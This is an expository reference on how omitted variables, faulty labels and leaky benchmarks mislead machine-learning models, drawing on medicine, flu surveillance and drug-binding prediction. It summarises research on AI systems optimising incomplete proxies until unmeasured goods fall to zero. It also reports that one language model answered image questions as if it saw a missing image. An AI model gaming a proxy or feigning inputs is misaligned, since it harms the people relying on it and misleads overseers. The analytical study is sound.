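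In *MACE-POLAR-1*, Batatia, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) built a model that assigns charge and spin to each atom, revises them twice in response to the electric potential they create, and adjusts them to match the total charge and spin given as input. They report a fourfold improvement over short-range models on interactions between proteins and the molecules that bind to them. Short-range models trained on the same dataset can also receive these totals, so the gain suggests that the architecture limited accuracy once the missing variables were supplied.

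### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a large research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one dataset, they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Another system, which was less accurate but had rules people could read, had learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

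Patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care, which worked well. Caruana and colleagues re-examined a dataset of 14,199 patients, whose 46 inputs covered medical history, examinations, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment that followed. A newer type of model, which scored 0.857 on held-out patients, also learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of death.

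The bias formula explains the reversal. In an invented example, asthma adds 10 percentage points to the risk of death for a given level of care (b = 10), and intensive care takes away 20 (c = −20). If 80% of patients with asthma receive intensive care and 20% of the others do, then d = 0.6, and the model learns that asthma changes the risk by 10 − 20 × 0.6 = −2 points. If hospitals then used the model to decide whom to admit, they might send patients with asthma home. If both groups were equally likely to receive intensive care, d would be 0 and the model would learn that asthma adds 10 points. Intensive care is not strictly a confounder here, because asthma led to the care rather than the reverse, but the formula still holds.

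The asthma rule improves the model's score on a held-out test because the test patients received the same care as the training patients. In slides from 2022, Caruana notes that such a model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict how patients will fare under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The label is also partly at fault, because death after treatment is a poor proxy for the need for treatment.

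Adding treatment to the inputs would not have fully solved the problem. If nearly every patient with asthma received intensive care, the records would contain little evidence of how such patients fare without it, and doctors could not ethically withhold care to find out. The project's researchers knew of several ways to correct how the neural networks handled asthma, such as removing asthma from the inputs. They still chose logistic regression for use with patients because they could not inspect the networks for similar patterns that nobody had noticed. The networks may have contained some, since the newer model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that those patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

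### Flu estimates from web searches

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like symptoms. The official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took one to two weeks to appear, while search data was available within about a day. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search queries with the CDC's figures and kept the 45 that matched best. The model had no information about why people were searching. If news coverage doubles the number of searches per sick person, a model of this kind will estimate twice as much flu.

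In the spring of 2009, a new flu strain, H1N1, spread outside the usual season. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared the model's estimates with ten seasons of health records. In New York City, flu-like illness peaked at 14.3% of emergency-department visits, but the model's estimate peaked at only 1.4%. The two series still rose and fell together, with an R² of 0.78. R² measures how closely points fit a straight line, whatever its slope. The slope here was only 0.05, so the estimates barely responded to a large outbreak.

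In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (2011), Cook, Conrad and colleagues from Google and the CDC looked for the cause in the model's search queries. Queries about flu complications and their symptoms, such as a misspelling of "pneumonia", made up 48% of the original model's search volume. During the pandemic, searches for "symptoms of flu" continued to track the CDC's figures, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia fell well below the level implied by their earlier relation to those figures. The engineers rebuilt the model in September 2009 with about 160 queries, most of them more directly about flu. The new model's correlation with the CDC's figures for the first wave was 0.945, compared with 0.29 for the original, but unlike the original, it had been trained on data from that wave.

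The rebuilt model failed in the opposite direction, estimating a national peak of 10.6% of doctor visits in the 2012/13 season when the official figure was 6.1%. R² was still 0.90, but the slope was 1.91. Correlation cannot detect this kind of error, because doubling every estimate leaves the correlation unchanged. Cook and colleagues had concluded that both models performed well during the pandemic as a whole, although the original model's typical error had tripled. Olson and colleagues reject simple correlation as a sufficient test. The correlation also depended on small choices. For the first wave nationally, Olson and colleagues report an R² of 0.91 for the original model. Cook and colleagues, who used slightly different dates and left out two weeks of intense media attention, obtained a correlation of 0.29 (an R² of about 0.08).

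Changes in search behaviour are a plausible but unproven cause. Google never published the full list of queries, so outsiders could not check each one. Overfitting is a serious rival explanation, because among 50 million queries some will match a few winters of data by chance. That could account for much of the failure in 2009, when the flu arrived out of season. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, attributes the later overestimates to news coverage and to searches by people with similar illnesses. The model's target, flu-like illness, was also an imperfect measure of flu. According to *Monitoring Influenza Activity in the United States*, the estimates shared 88% of their variance with the CDC's figures for flu-like illness but only 51% with laboratory-confirmed flu.

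Researchers later reduced the errors without measuring why people searched. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) trained a correction on the previous three weeks of estimates and official figures, which show how searches have recently related to illness. The correction reduced mean squared error by 44% over five seasons and by 80% in 2012/13. When a missing variable changes slowly, recent errors reflect its effect, so a model can use those errors in place of the variable. The searches were still useful. In *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, Preis and Moat (2014) found that adding them to past flu levels reduced the average error of new estimates by 16% to 53%. Google was not using recent official figures to correct its estimates in 2012/13, and it stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

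### Signs that a variable is missing

The clearest sign of an omitted variable is a set of cases with the same inputs and different outcomes, as with the silver clusters. Noisy labels produce the same pattern, so researchers need repeated measurements to rule them out. In most datasets no two cases match exactly, and the conflict appears indirectly, when scores level off for models of every type. The Fragile Families Challenge showed something like this pattern, but a bad loss function shared by all the models in a field would also produce it.

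The location of the errors is more informative. Ko and colleagues trained the older design on a chain of ten carbon atoms, with and without an extra proton at one end. In the molecule with the proton, the errors in the predicted forces were small near the proton but large in the far half of the chain, where the model could not detect it. Google Flu Trends' errors ran in one direction for a whole season. Noise alone would not produce such patterns, although a badly trained model might.

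An omitted confounder can also make an input appear to have an implausible effect, as with asthma, or make a model fail in a new setting even on cases that resemble its training data. Neither sign shows which variable is missing, and people can spot an implausible effect only if they can interpret the model.

The strongest evidence comes from adding the missing variable and retraining the same architecture on the same cases with the same loss. If the variable's absence caused the failure, the model should improve, as the iron models did. A useful control is to shuffle the new values among the cases before training. If the shuffled values help as much as the real ones, the improvement came from something other than the variable's information.

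## Why the two causes can produce the same scores

Adding a missing variable to the inputs does not always reveal that it was missing. If the label doesn't reflect the variable either, the retrained model will score no better than the old one, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the inputs were complete.

### Three worlds with the same score

This example is invented. A restaurant guide wants software to predict how much each diner will enjoy a meal. Enjoyment, Y, depends on the quality of the food, A, the quality of the service, B, and chance:

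Y = A + B + noise

The three parts are independent, with means of zero and variances of 1, 1 and 0.5, so Y has a variance of 2.5. R² is the fraction by which a model's squared error is lower than the null baseline's, as in the Fragile Families Challenge. The best possible model with data on both food and service would have an R² of 1 − 0.5/2.5 = 0.80, because its only error would come from the noise.

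In world one, the guide trains its software on diners' enjoyment but has no data on service. The best available prediction is A, which leaves out both B and the noise, so R² is 1 − 1.5/2.5 = 0.40.

In world two, the guide has data on food and service, but it trains and scores the software on food quality alone. The label contains only A, so the model learns to ignore service. This model also predicts A, with an R² of 0.40 against enjoyment.

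In world three, the guide has no data on service and uses the food label. The model again predicts A. The table gives each model's R² against enjoyment, before and after the guide tries to fix it.

| World | Original model | Service data added | Label changed to enjoyment | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One: no service data | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Two: label covers only food | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
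| Three: both faults | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The three original models make identical predictions, so they score the same on any measure of how well they predict enjoyment. The guide might still notice that in world two the software scores a perfect 1 on its own label while diners complain. But measurement noise in the food label can hide this clue. If the noise has a variance of 1.5, the model's R² against the label is 1/2.5 = 0.40, the same as the benchmark score in world one.

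World three is the most misleading because a team that tries one remedy at a time will see no improvement from either and may abandon both. The team can avoid this with a two-by-two design, training four models, one for each combination of old or new inputs with the old or new label. It must score all four against the same measure of the goal. If the guide scored them on food quality, a model would get no credit for using the service data. The blog post *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* argues more generally that people can't infer causal structure well, even from randomised trials, without testing the full set of combinations.

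The design can only test a variable and a label that somebody has thought of. If all four models score 0.40, the cause may be some other variable or too little data. Poor measurement can also make an important variable look minor. If the service data contains random errors with a variance of 1, the errors hide half of the variation in B, and adding the data in world one raises R² to only 0.60. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, point out that researchers who adjust for confounders also assume, often without saying so, that they measured those confounders without error.

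### Objectives that leave out part of the goal

The two faults arise independently in the restaurant example, but in practice they may have a common origin, because something that is hard to measure tends to be missing from both the inputs and the label.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system that optimises an objective that leaves out part of the goal. In the model, the world has L attributes, and people's utility rises with each of them, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The designers give the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and the system keeps changing the world to increase the proxy.

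Their example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers reward the system only for revenue and engagement.

Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and that diversity and well-being start at 6 each, so utility starts at 16. The system first uses spare resources to increase revenue and engagement, then takes resources from diversity and well-being. If it treats the attributes in each pair equally, utility peaks at 20, when all four equal 5. But the proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. At that point the proxy has risen from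 4 to 14.1, and utility has fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

With any proxy of this kind, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the system can lower it and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. If the process settles, every omitted attribute therefore ends at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimising any such proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and some omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough.

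In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects to both conditions. The condition on changing the world excludes every utility function with a lower limit, but a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. The other condition may not hold. In one of Neth's examples, with two attributes, optimising only one leads to a utility of about 4.25, which is a loss if utility started at 6 but a gain if it started at 4. He proposes a different condition, that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that any achievable state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Under this condition, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. This seems a better account of when proxies do harm, though it does not indicate how soon the harm occurs.

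Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that designers can avoid the loss by keeping the omitted attributes constant or by updating the proxy as the world changes. Neth replies that both remedies may require designers to measure the attributes they left out because they could not measure them. Designers would then need new data before they could change the metric, as in world three. He sees more promise in stopping whenever things start to get worse, which requires people to know only the direction of change. Similarly, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, even a crudely specified proxy can improve on the status quo if the system optimising it is not too capable.

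The model describes systems that change the world. A system that only predicts does less damage, because leaving service out of a prediction does not make service worse. But if restaurants competed for a high predicted score, owners might dismiss waiters to pay for better cooks. The software could then still rate the food very accurately while diners enjoyed their meals less.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

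A hidden confounder can link the two causes in a different way, by supplying the shortcut a model uses to get its score. One of the best documented cases is the pneumonia example at the start of this reference, in which a model recognised hospitals partly by a metal token. The study behind it, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. According to the labels, 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

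A model trained on scans from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out scans from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The model got much of the higher score by telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan had an AUC of 0.861. When the researchers tested the model on each hospital's scans separately, its AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH.

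To check this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only the split between the hospitals varied. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model's AUC was 0.739 on held-out scans from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on held-out scans and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scans included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the fall is uncertain. But all four unequal groups produced higher scores on held-out scans and lower scores in Indiana than the balanced group did.

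The hospital's identity carried information about both a missing variable and a faulty label. Most of Mount Sinai's scans came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while Indiana's all came from outpatients. The model did not receive any measure of how ill a patient was beyond what the image showed. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted a scan as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, which the other hospitals' labels did less readily. Some of the difference in pneumonia rates may therefore reflect a looser definition of pneumonia. The AUC of 0.931 does not show how much each fault contributed.

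Adding the hospital's name to the inputs would probably change little, because the images already reveal it. A separate model identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH scans. Covering the metal tokens would not hide the source. When the researchers divided each NIH scan into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Some researchers instead train models in ways that make the hospital harder to identify. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction for Cross-Hospital Chest X-ray Transfer via Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that this sometimes improves predictions at a new hospital. When it does not, the reason may be that hiding the hospital removes a shortcut without supplying the information the shortcut stood for. *When Shift Happens* (2025) argues for adding variables that carry information about a hidden confounder,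 even if they do not affect the outcome. For pneumonia, these might include the ward where staff took the scan.

Some shortcuts can go undetected even when a model is tested at a new hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for models meant to detect the condition. A model that relies on drains might score well at any hospital that treats its patients this way. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department it could miss patients who do not yet have a drain.

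### Chemists' styles in drug discovery data

In drug discovery, the hidden confounder may be the chemist. Many researchers train models to predict whether a molecule will be active against a given protein, using public data such as ChEMBL, a database of measurements from the scientific literature. Chemists have favourite proteins to work on and favourite parts to build molecules from. A model that recognises whose molecule it has received can therefore make a fair guess about which proteins the molecule acts on, without learning anything about why it binds to them. (The number of cells in a sample can be a similar confounder in cell biology.)

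In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested this idea in two steps. They first trained a model to use a molecule's fingerprint, a list encoding the small chemical structures it contains, to predict which of 1,815 authors had published it. They tested the model on molecules whose central structure did not appear in the training data. Its top five guesses included a correct author for 60% of these molecules, compared with 0.15% for guesses based only on how often each author appeared.

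They then trained a second model to predict activity from the protein's identity and the first model's 1,815 author probabilities, without the fingerprint. The table gives its average AUC over five random splits of the data, alongside results for models of the same type with other inputs.

| Inputs, besides the protein's identity | AUC |
|---|---|
| Molecular weight | 0.517 |
| Author probabilities | 0.652 |
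| Fingerprint | 0.656 |
| Author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 |

Scores varied by about 0.065 from one split to another, so the last three are practically the same. Blevins and Quigley conclude that a model can achieve much of the usual performance by learning chemists' habits.

Their result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the author probabilities come from the fingerprint and retain much of its information. Blevins and Quigley could recover individual structural features from the probabilities alone, with a typical AUC of about 0.9. The second model may therefore have learned some real chemistry. A cleaner test would use molecules from authors who do not appear in the training data, which Blevins and Quigley recommend for future benchmarks. The models were also simple and not very accurate, so the finding may not extend to better ones. Blevins and Quigley also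 have a commercial interest. They founded Leash Bio, which, according to Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat*, trains its main model entirely on its own measurements rather than public data.

If they are right, the remedy differs from the one for chest X-rays. The pneumonia model lacked information about how ill the patients were. Here the molecule and the protein should largely determine whether the two bind, so the inputs may already be sufficient. Adding author probabilities to the fingerprint barely changed the AUC. The main fault would be that the same chemists' work appears in both the training and test data of the benchmark, which developers could address without measuring anything new about the molecules.

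### Causal structures behind a proxy

These cases all involve a goal, a proxy, some inputs and sometimes a hidden variable. In the 2025 workshop paper *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi put all four into a single formal framework. They conclude that a model that learns without accounting for the causal structure behind its data can make the proxy and the goal diverge, and they distinguish three structures: confounding, mirror confounding and cascading.

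Confounding occurs when something affects both the proxy and the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. The reward model may then learn to favour length, and selecting its highest-scoring answers will produce longer ones that are no better. This failure arises because the reward model has no direct measure of informativeness, but it looks like metric gaming.

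Mirror confounding is a new structure, which the paper's abstract names but does not define. Majka and colleagues adapted the cascading structure from earlier work, and its name suggests a chain of causes, in which order matters. Understanding fractions raises a pupil's test marks, but a school that raises marks by leaking the questions does not improve understanding. Practice improves understanding, so a school that scores itself on hours of practice may well improve understanding by raising that score. Marks and practice might still predict understanding equally well in past records.

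A strong correlation between a proxy and a goal is therefore not enough to justify optimising the proxy. The conference talk *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* also argues this.

The damage also depends on the size of the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount. If extreme gaps are fairly common, the highest scores may come mostly from designs that the metric badly overrates, and selecting for still higher scores can worsen performance on the goal. A hidden confounder could plausibly create such gaps, for example when a hospital submits scans that all carry a misleading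 marker.

### Blurring, guessing or abstaining

When a missing variable leaves several outcomes possible, the metric determines which prediction scores best. Suppose a courier's parcels take 2 days by air and 7 days by road. The courier sends 60% of them by air but does not record which ones.

If the courier scores predictions by squared error, the best prediction for every parcel is the average, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4 days, although no parcel takes 4 days. The same effect blurred GraphCast's storms. If a prediction counts only when it is exactly right, the best prediction for every parcel is 2 days, which is wrong for 40% of them.

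Now suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 2, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Predicting 2 days would then earn an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 points, so it is better to answer "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses k points, answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is two-thirds when the penalty is 2 points and zero when there is no penalty, in which case a model loses nothing by guessing, however little information it has.

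The same gap in the records can therefore make a model look vague, overconfident or unhelpful, depending on how the courier scores its forecasts. Replacing squared error would get rid of the forecasts of 4 days, so someone who sees only those forecasts might reasonably blame the metric. The change might be worth making, since customers may prefer to be told "2 or 7 days". But no metric can identify which parcels went by road. Once the courier records the route, the correct delivery day is the best answer under all three scoring rules.

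## Testing the metric

The two-by-two design in the restaurant example requires new data and four rounds of training. Researchers can often check the metric first, using models and data they already have.

Drug discovery offers good examples, because several groups have recently re-examined its benchmarks. A drug usually works by attaching to a protein in the body. Chemists call the attaching molecule a ligand, the pair a complex, and the strength of the attachment the binding affinity. They express affinity on a logarithmic scale called pK, where one unit is a tenfold difference. Chemists want to predict how strongly new ligands will bind, including to little-studied proteins, so that they can decide which molecules are worth making.

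### Rescoring the same predictions

The easiest test is to rescore the same predictions on the same test cases with different metrics. If the models stay in the same order, a developer would pick the same model with any of those metrics, although all of them may share a fault. If the order changes, the developer needs a reason to prefer one metric.

In LIT-PCBA, a benchmark from 2020, a model ranks a long list of molecules for each of 15 proteins. A few molecules on each list are active, meaning they affected the protein in laboratory tests. The usual metric is the enrichment factor, the proportion of molecules in the top 1% of the ranking that are active divided by the proportion that are active in the whole list. A random ranking scores about 1.

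Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*, rescored published results for two neural networks that compare molecules in three dimensions and for a simpler method that compares their fingerprints. The networks' developers had reported only the median across the benchmark's 15 proteins, which was 1.46 for one network, 1.80 for the other and 1.31 for fingerprints. Fingerprints had the highest mean, at 2.49, while both networks scored 2.18.

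This reversal depends on a single protein, so it does not show that the mean is the better metric. The fingerprint method scored 16.67 on that protein, but the test list contains only six active molecules, and ranking just one of them in the top 1% produces this score. Without that protein, the means would be about 1.5 for fingerprints and 2.3 for each network. The median is less sensitive to such flukes, but it also does not reflect extremely high scores on a few proteins. A company that studies many proteins and profits from a few large successes might reasonably prefer the mean.

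Changing the type of metric can also change how models rank. In *Robustly interrogating machine learning-based scoring functions*, Durant, Boyles and colleagues (2025) tested programs that predict affinity from the three-dimensional structure of a complex. For one test, they removed all peptides (short chains of amino acids) from the training data and then tested the programs on peptides. The best correlation between predicted and measured affinity was 0.37, and a model given no information about the peptide reached 0.32. But when the researchers measured the size of the errors, the model without the peptide was the most accurate. Correlation doesn't show whether predictions are consistently too high or too spread out, as with Google's flu estimates. Such errors matter to a chemist who needs the actual affinity, but not to one who only wants to know which peptide binds best.

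### Adding reference points to the scale

A second test keeps the model and the metric unchanged and scores a null baseline and a positive baseline on the same cases. The positive baseline is a predictor that researchers already know to be good, such as a second laboratory's measurements of the same complexes.

Suppose that always predicting the average affinity gives a typical error of 2.2 pK units, a model gives 1.5 and the second laboratory gives 0.7. The model has then covered (2.2 − 1.5)/(2.2 − 0.7), or about 47%, of the distance from knowing nothing to a repeated measurement. If the second laboratory scored no better than the average, the metric would be unable to recognise a good prediction, and ranking models by it would be pointless. (Researchers have calibrated metrics in a similar way for predicting the effects of genetic changes on cells.)

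A lookup baseline, which copies its answers from similar training cases, is harder to beat than a null baseline. Huang and colleagues built one for LIT-PCBA that involves no learning and ranks each molecule by how similar its fingerprint is to that of the nearest active molecule in the training set. In a version of the test that allows several reference molecules per protein, its median enrichment factor was 4.15, the same as that of both neural networks. Huang and colleagues conclude that the benchmark rewards memorisation and that its published results are not evidence of progress.

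The exact tie is partly a coincidence. All three medians are the scores for the same protein, for which each method ranked one of its 24 active molecules in the top 1%. The means were 4.35 for the lookup baseline and 4.66 and 5.21 for the networks. The baseline also had an advantage, because it could search all the active training molecules, while the networks' protocol uses a small set of reference molecules for each protein. The baseline's mean fell to 2.34, about half the networks' scores, when it could search only those reference molecules. The networks therefore seem to extract something useful from the reference molecules, though no more than a simple search of the training set provides.

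The audit also found uneven overlap between the training and test sets. Of more than 350 pairs of closely similar active molecules, 323 belong to one protein. The two sets also share 2,491 inactive molecules if one ignores differences in the spatial arrangement of their atoms, but the test lists have about 656,000 inactive entries. Huang and colleagues, who work for the company SieveStack, call the benchmark beyond repair, but these counts alone don't support so strong a claim. Still, LIT-PCBA's designers built it to replace earlier benchmarks with similar biases and used a special procedure to reduce them, so the overlap is a reason to give a replacement benchmark the same tests as the old one.

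### Removing an input that should matter

In a third test, researchers remove an input that the task should require, retrain the model and score it on the same cases with the same metric. A sharp drop shows that the score depended on that input, but if the score stays about the same, a high score on this benchmark is no evidence that a model uses the input.

Most programs that predict affinity from structure train on PDBbind, a database of about 19,000 complexes with known structures and measured affinities. Their developers usually test them on CASF-2016, a set of 285 complexes with five ligands for each of 57 proteins. Durant and colleagues trained one model on the ligand's chemical properties alone, another on the types of amino acid near the binding site, and a third on both. None of these three models received the three-dimensional structure, so they could not learn how the ligand fits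 into the protein. The researchers also retrained five published models that receive the structure. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured affinity.

| Inputs | CASF-2016 | Same ligand, different proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand only | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Protein only | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Both, without the structure | 0.85 | 0.27 |
| Both, with the structure (five published models) | 0.74 to 0.82 | 0.17 to 0.35 |

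On CASF-2016, no published model scored higher than the model given both the protein and the ligand but no structure. The last column shows results on a harder test that Durant and colleagues built from 365 complexes, in which the same ligand binds to different proteins with very different strengths. A model given only the ligand fails this test because it must predict the same strength for every protein. The published models also did poorly, and none beat the model given only the protein.

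These results show that a good CASF-2016 score doesn't establish that a model has learned how molecules fit together. The published models may still use the structure, since two models can reach the same score in different ways. Researchers can check a particular model by corrupting its input without retraining it. Durant and colleagues placed each ligand in a randomly chosen wrong protein and found that the models' predictions still correlated with its affinity for the right one. They also pushed ligands into their proteins one ångström at a time until the atoms overlapped, which is physically impossible. Most models lost accuracy only gradually, but one that had first been trained to recognise plausible positions lost most or all of its accuracy, as it should. The models therefore respond to the structure to some extent, but rely heavily on recognising the ligand.

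Some of what a model learns from the ligand alone may be real chemistry. For example, a large molecule can touch many proteins in more places than a small one can. Durant and colleagues accept that such patterns can be useful for ligands and proteins like those in the training data. The surviving score is a reason to doubt the benchmark as a test of binding, but not to discard every prediction.

Benchmarks for medical images can fail the same test. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) used ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays. They trained a fairly small text-only language model on the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original model came out a year before the benchmark, so it is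 unlikely to have seen the test questions. It must have used patterns in the questions and answer options.

The text-only model had trained on thousands of questions from the same source, which the radiologists presumably had not. Its higher score shows that many answers can be inferred from the text of the questions, but not that the other models ignore the X-rays. Asadi and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the images from six other image and video benchmarks without telling the models. Four leading models of 2025 kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

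That percentage includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model answers questions with four options and gets 60% right with the images and 45% without them. It keeps 75% of its accuracy. But guessing alone would give 25%, so the model keeps only 20 of the 35 points it had above chance, or 57%.

The result of this test also depends on whether researchers tell the model that the input is missing. One of the four models, GPT-5.1, did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. When they said nothing, it answered as though it could see an image. Benchmark developers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess, so they probably miss some.

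### Removing overlap between training and test cases

A model can also score well because its training data contains cases almost identical to those in the test set. To test for this, researchers delete the training cases that resemble test cases, retrain the same architecture and score it on the same test set. As a control, they can instead delete an equal number of training cases at random and retrain, since any model may get worse with less data.

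Graber, Stockinger and colleagues did this for PDBbind in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (2025). They counted two complexes as near-duplicates if the proteins had similar shapes, similar ligands sat in similar positions and the affinities differed by less than one pK unit. They found nearly 600 such pairs between the training data and the CASF test sets, involving 49% of the test complexes. To create a cleaned training set, CleanSplit, they removed the training complexes in these pairs and others that shared a ligand and a similar affinity with a test complex, together about 4% of the training data. They also removed another 7.8% that nearly duplicated other training complexes.

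The table gives root-mean-square errors on CASF-2016, in pK units. Pafnucy is a model from 2018, and GEMS is the researchers' own.

| Model | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar training complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's error rose by 42%. Its predicted affinities had typically been wrong by a factor of about 11, and were now wrong by a factor of about 30. The performance of GenScore, another published model, fell much less. GEMS's error also rose only slightly, but the researchers had improved its design after poor first results on CleanSplit, so its small rise is weaker evidence about overlap than Pafnucy's large one.

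Graber and colleagues conclude from the last row that GEMS needs the protein once the overlap is gone, but the evidence for this is modest. Removing the protein raised the error by 0.20 with the original training data and by 0.26 with CleanSplit. Even with CleanSplit, the version without the protein had an error within 0.09 of Pafnucy's, and Pafnucy used both the protein and the ligand.

Loss of data probably does not explain the drops. Thinning out near-duplicates within the training data removed about twice as many complexes as removing the overlap with the test sets, yet it improved GEMS's test results. The filter is a greater concern because it uses the affinities that models have to predict. A training complex that closely resembles a test complex usually stays in if its affinity is very different. CleanSplit therefore removes the near-duplicates that would help a model and keeps those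 that would mislead it, which may exaggerate the drops. The researchers kept these complexes because small chemical changes that greatly alter affinity are informative.

The version of GEMS trained on all of PDBbind had an error of 1.483 on the 144 test complexes that had no near-duplicates in the original training data. Its error on the full test set was 1.223, which implies an error of about 0.88 on the rest. The version trained on CleanSplit had an error of 1.367 on the same 144 complexes. Cleaning the training data therefore worsened the benchmark score but improved predictions for less familiar complexes.

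Overlap also affects which designs developers keep. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which discourages memorisation. According to the supplement to *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, the versions of GEMS that scored best on CASF after training on PDBbind used very little dropout. More dropout improved results on held-out parts of the training data but lowered CASF scores. A developer who selected designs by CASF score would therefore have chosen the ones that memorised most.

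CleanSplit does not test models on new proteins, since a complex can stay in the training set with the same protein as a test complex if its ligand is different enough. *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) reorganised the database so that no test protein shares more than half of its aligned sequence with a training protein. *HonestAffinity* (Wei, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on this version. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.747 with measured affinity on CASF-2016, but only 0.433 on the most strictly filtered of the new test sets.

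This is a gap between two test sets rather than a drop after retraining, and some of it comes from the metric. Wei and colleagues also retrained Pafnucy, which had a correlation of 0.658 on CASF-2016 and 0.475 on the strictest set. Yet its typical error was larger on CASF-2016, at 1.80 compared with 1.62. Errors of the same size lower the correlation less when the true affinities vary more, as they probably do in CASF-2016. Someone who looked only at the correlations would overestimate how much worse Pafnucy's predictions become on unfamiliar proteins.

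Comparisons within each test set are more informative. Wei and colleagues trained their model with and without the output of ESM-2, a neural network trained on a vast number of protein sequences. Adding this output raised the correlation on CASF-2016 from 0.713 to 0.747 but lowered it on the strictest set from 0.497 to 0.433. The drop is too large to be easily explained by which complexes happened to be in the test set, but the gain is less certain. Graber and colleagues found that similar inputs helped GEMS on CleanSplit, perhaps because CleanSplit retains familiar proteins. Developers who rely on either CASF-2016 or CleanSplit might therefore choose a design that does worse on new proteins.

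A fall in the score does not explain why a model fails on unfamiliar cases. Pafnucy may have been trained on too few kinds of protein, it may represent the structure poorly, or its inputs may lack necessary information. About a third of the affinity labels in PDBbind are IC50 values, which depend on experimental conditions. Li and colleagues note that IC50 values for the same complex can differ up to tenfold between experiments. A model that receives only the structure cannot predict these differences, however carefully researchers separate the training and test sets.

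### Measuring the goal on a sample

The most direct test compares the metric's scores with the goal itself. Researchers keep the models and their predictions the same, measure the goal on a sample of cases, even if that is slow or expensive, and check whether the models that score best also do best on the goal. If the two rankings disagree by more than chance would explain, the metric is a poor guide to choosing between those models.

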